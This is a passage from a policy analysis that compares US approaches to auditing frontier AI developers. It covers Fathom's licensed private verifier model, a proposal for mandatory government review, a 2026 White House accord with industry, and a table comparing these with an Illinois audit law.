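Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, makes the fullest case for it. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. Under the bill, the government sets the goal and competing assessors develop their own methods, so Congress doesn't have to write a particular test into law. An assessor whose methods fail can lose its licence.

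The weakness of this argument is that competition rewards verifiers for giving their customers what they want, and those customers are the developers. The threat of losing their licenses is supposed to keep verifiers strict, but catastrophes are rare, so a poor verifier could go for years without a visible failure. Fathom also describes verifiers as accountable for real-world outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with their immunity from most lawsuits.

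Fathom's own criticism of the bill is that the government should be able to make companies fix known weaknesses early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent. This seems right, because the July text gives officials very few options short of an emergency shutdown when a company doesn't follow an IVO's recommendation.

#### The case for government review

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic representative from New Jersey, has proposed mandatory government review. Government reviewers would not depend on developers for fees, and they could use classified intelligence about how criminals or foreign states might misuse a model. A legal duty to submit to review would also bind developers more firmly than CAISI's voluntary agreements do.

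The government would need many more testers than it has now. CAISI has only about $10 million a year, and mandatory reviews would soon create a backlog. Developers also have reason to fear politically motivated treatment, given Anthropic's clashes with the Trump administration. A president could delay a disfavored company's reviews or approve everything to help the industry.

The effect of leaving the licensing office unstaffed depends on whether a company must wait for approval or may release its model if the office misses a deadline. If the company must wait, an unstaffed office blocks every release, and the industry will press the president to fill it. If the company may proceed after the deadline, every model is approved by default. Developers would lobby for this second rule, and an administration that disliked oversight would have no reason to resist them.

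Mandatory government review would probably produce better evidence than private assessment if the administration were willing to carry it out, but private assessment would keep producing some evidence even if it were not. Congress could require both. Government testers would concentrate on cyberattacks and weapons, where secret information matters most, and private assessors would examine how each company manages its risks. Requiring both would cost developers more, but some outside scrutiny would continue if one system failed.

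### The White House accord

The administration chose an approach that involved no new law. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the closest existing example of private auditing without a statute.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's text. Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended behavior, and to assign an internal team to check those controls. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls work as intended. Both the internal team and the outside auditor or evaluator report to an independent committee of the company's board.

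Auditors under the accord check whether a company's controls work. In that respect their task is broader than in Illinois, where auditors mainly check whether the company followed its framework. But each company sets its own controls and chooses its auditor, and the published commitments do not require it to release the results.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", though it has no legal force. He told reporters that companies "have to self-police", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* also describes the accord as a self-regulatory framework. The accord does state that turning its commitments into law may make sense later.

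Even so, the accord was a notable change for an administration that had distrusted outside evaluators and whose president, Trump, had called fears of AI doom a hoax. It came five weeks before the midterm elections, at a time when a Quinnipiac poll found that more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI. Political pressure can produce an audit commitment quickly, but the companies may take the commitment less seriously if the pressure fades.

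#### Dates without penalties

The accord originally had no deadlines. The Super Intelligence Force, which had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), met the six companies on 3 December to set some. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an outside auditor and form its internal team by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have a board committee review its compliance by then.

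Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could sign a contract in December, announce it and then delay the audit.

| | Illinois act | IVO assessments under the FRONTIER Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to hire an auditor | From January 2028 | A year after the first suitable IVO gets a licence | By 31 December 2026 |
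| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The company, from licensed firms | The company |
| Who receives the report | The state and the public, with redactions | The under secretary in full; the public with redactions | A committee of the company's board |
| Highest penalty | $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million a day | None |
| Easiest way to end it | An amendment to the act | Never issuing a licence | A company's decision to stop |

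The accord is the quickest option to start and the easiest for companies to leave. A new president could not order the companies to abandon their auditors, so the audits would not automatically end with Trump's term. But each company could stop at any time, under any president, and no official could sue it for breaking the accord. If a company falsely told customers it had hired an auditor, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could act against it under general consumer law, though the commission's chairman is also a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the dates.

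The accord could still strengthen the laws that require audits. If the six companies meet the December deadline, they will have hired auditors a year before the Illinois audit requirement takes effect. The auditors will have to decide what to test and how to describe their findings, and both they and the companies will learn what the work costs. In the Illinois legislature's 2027 session, a company that had already hired an auditor would find it harder to argue that AI auditing is not ready.
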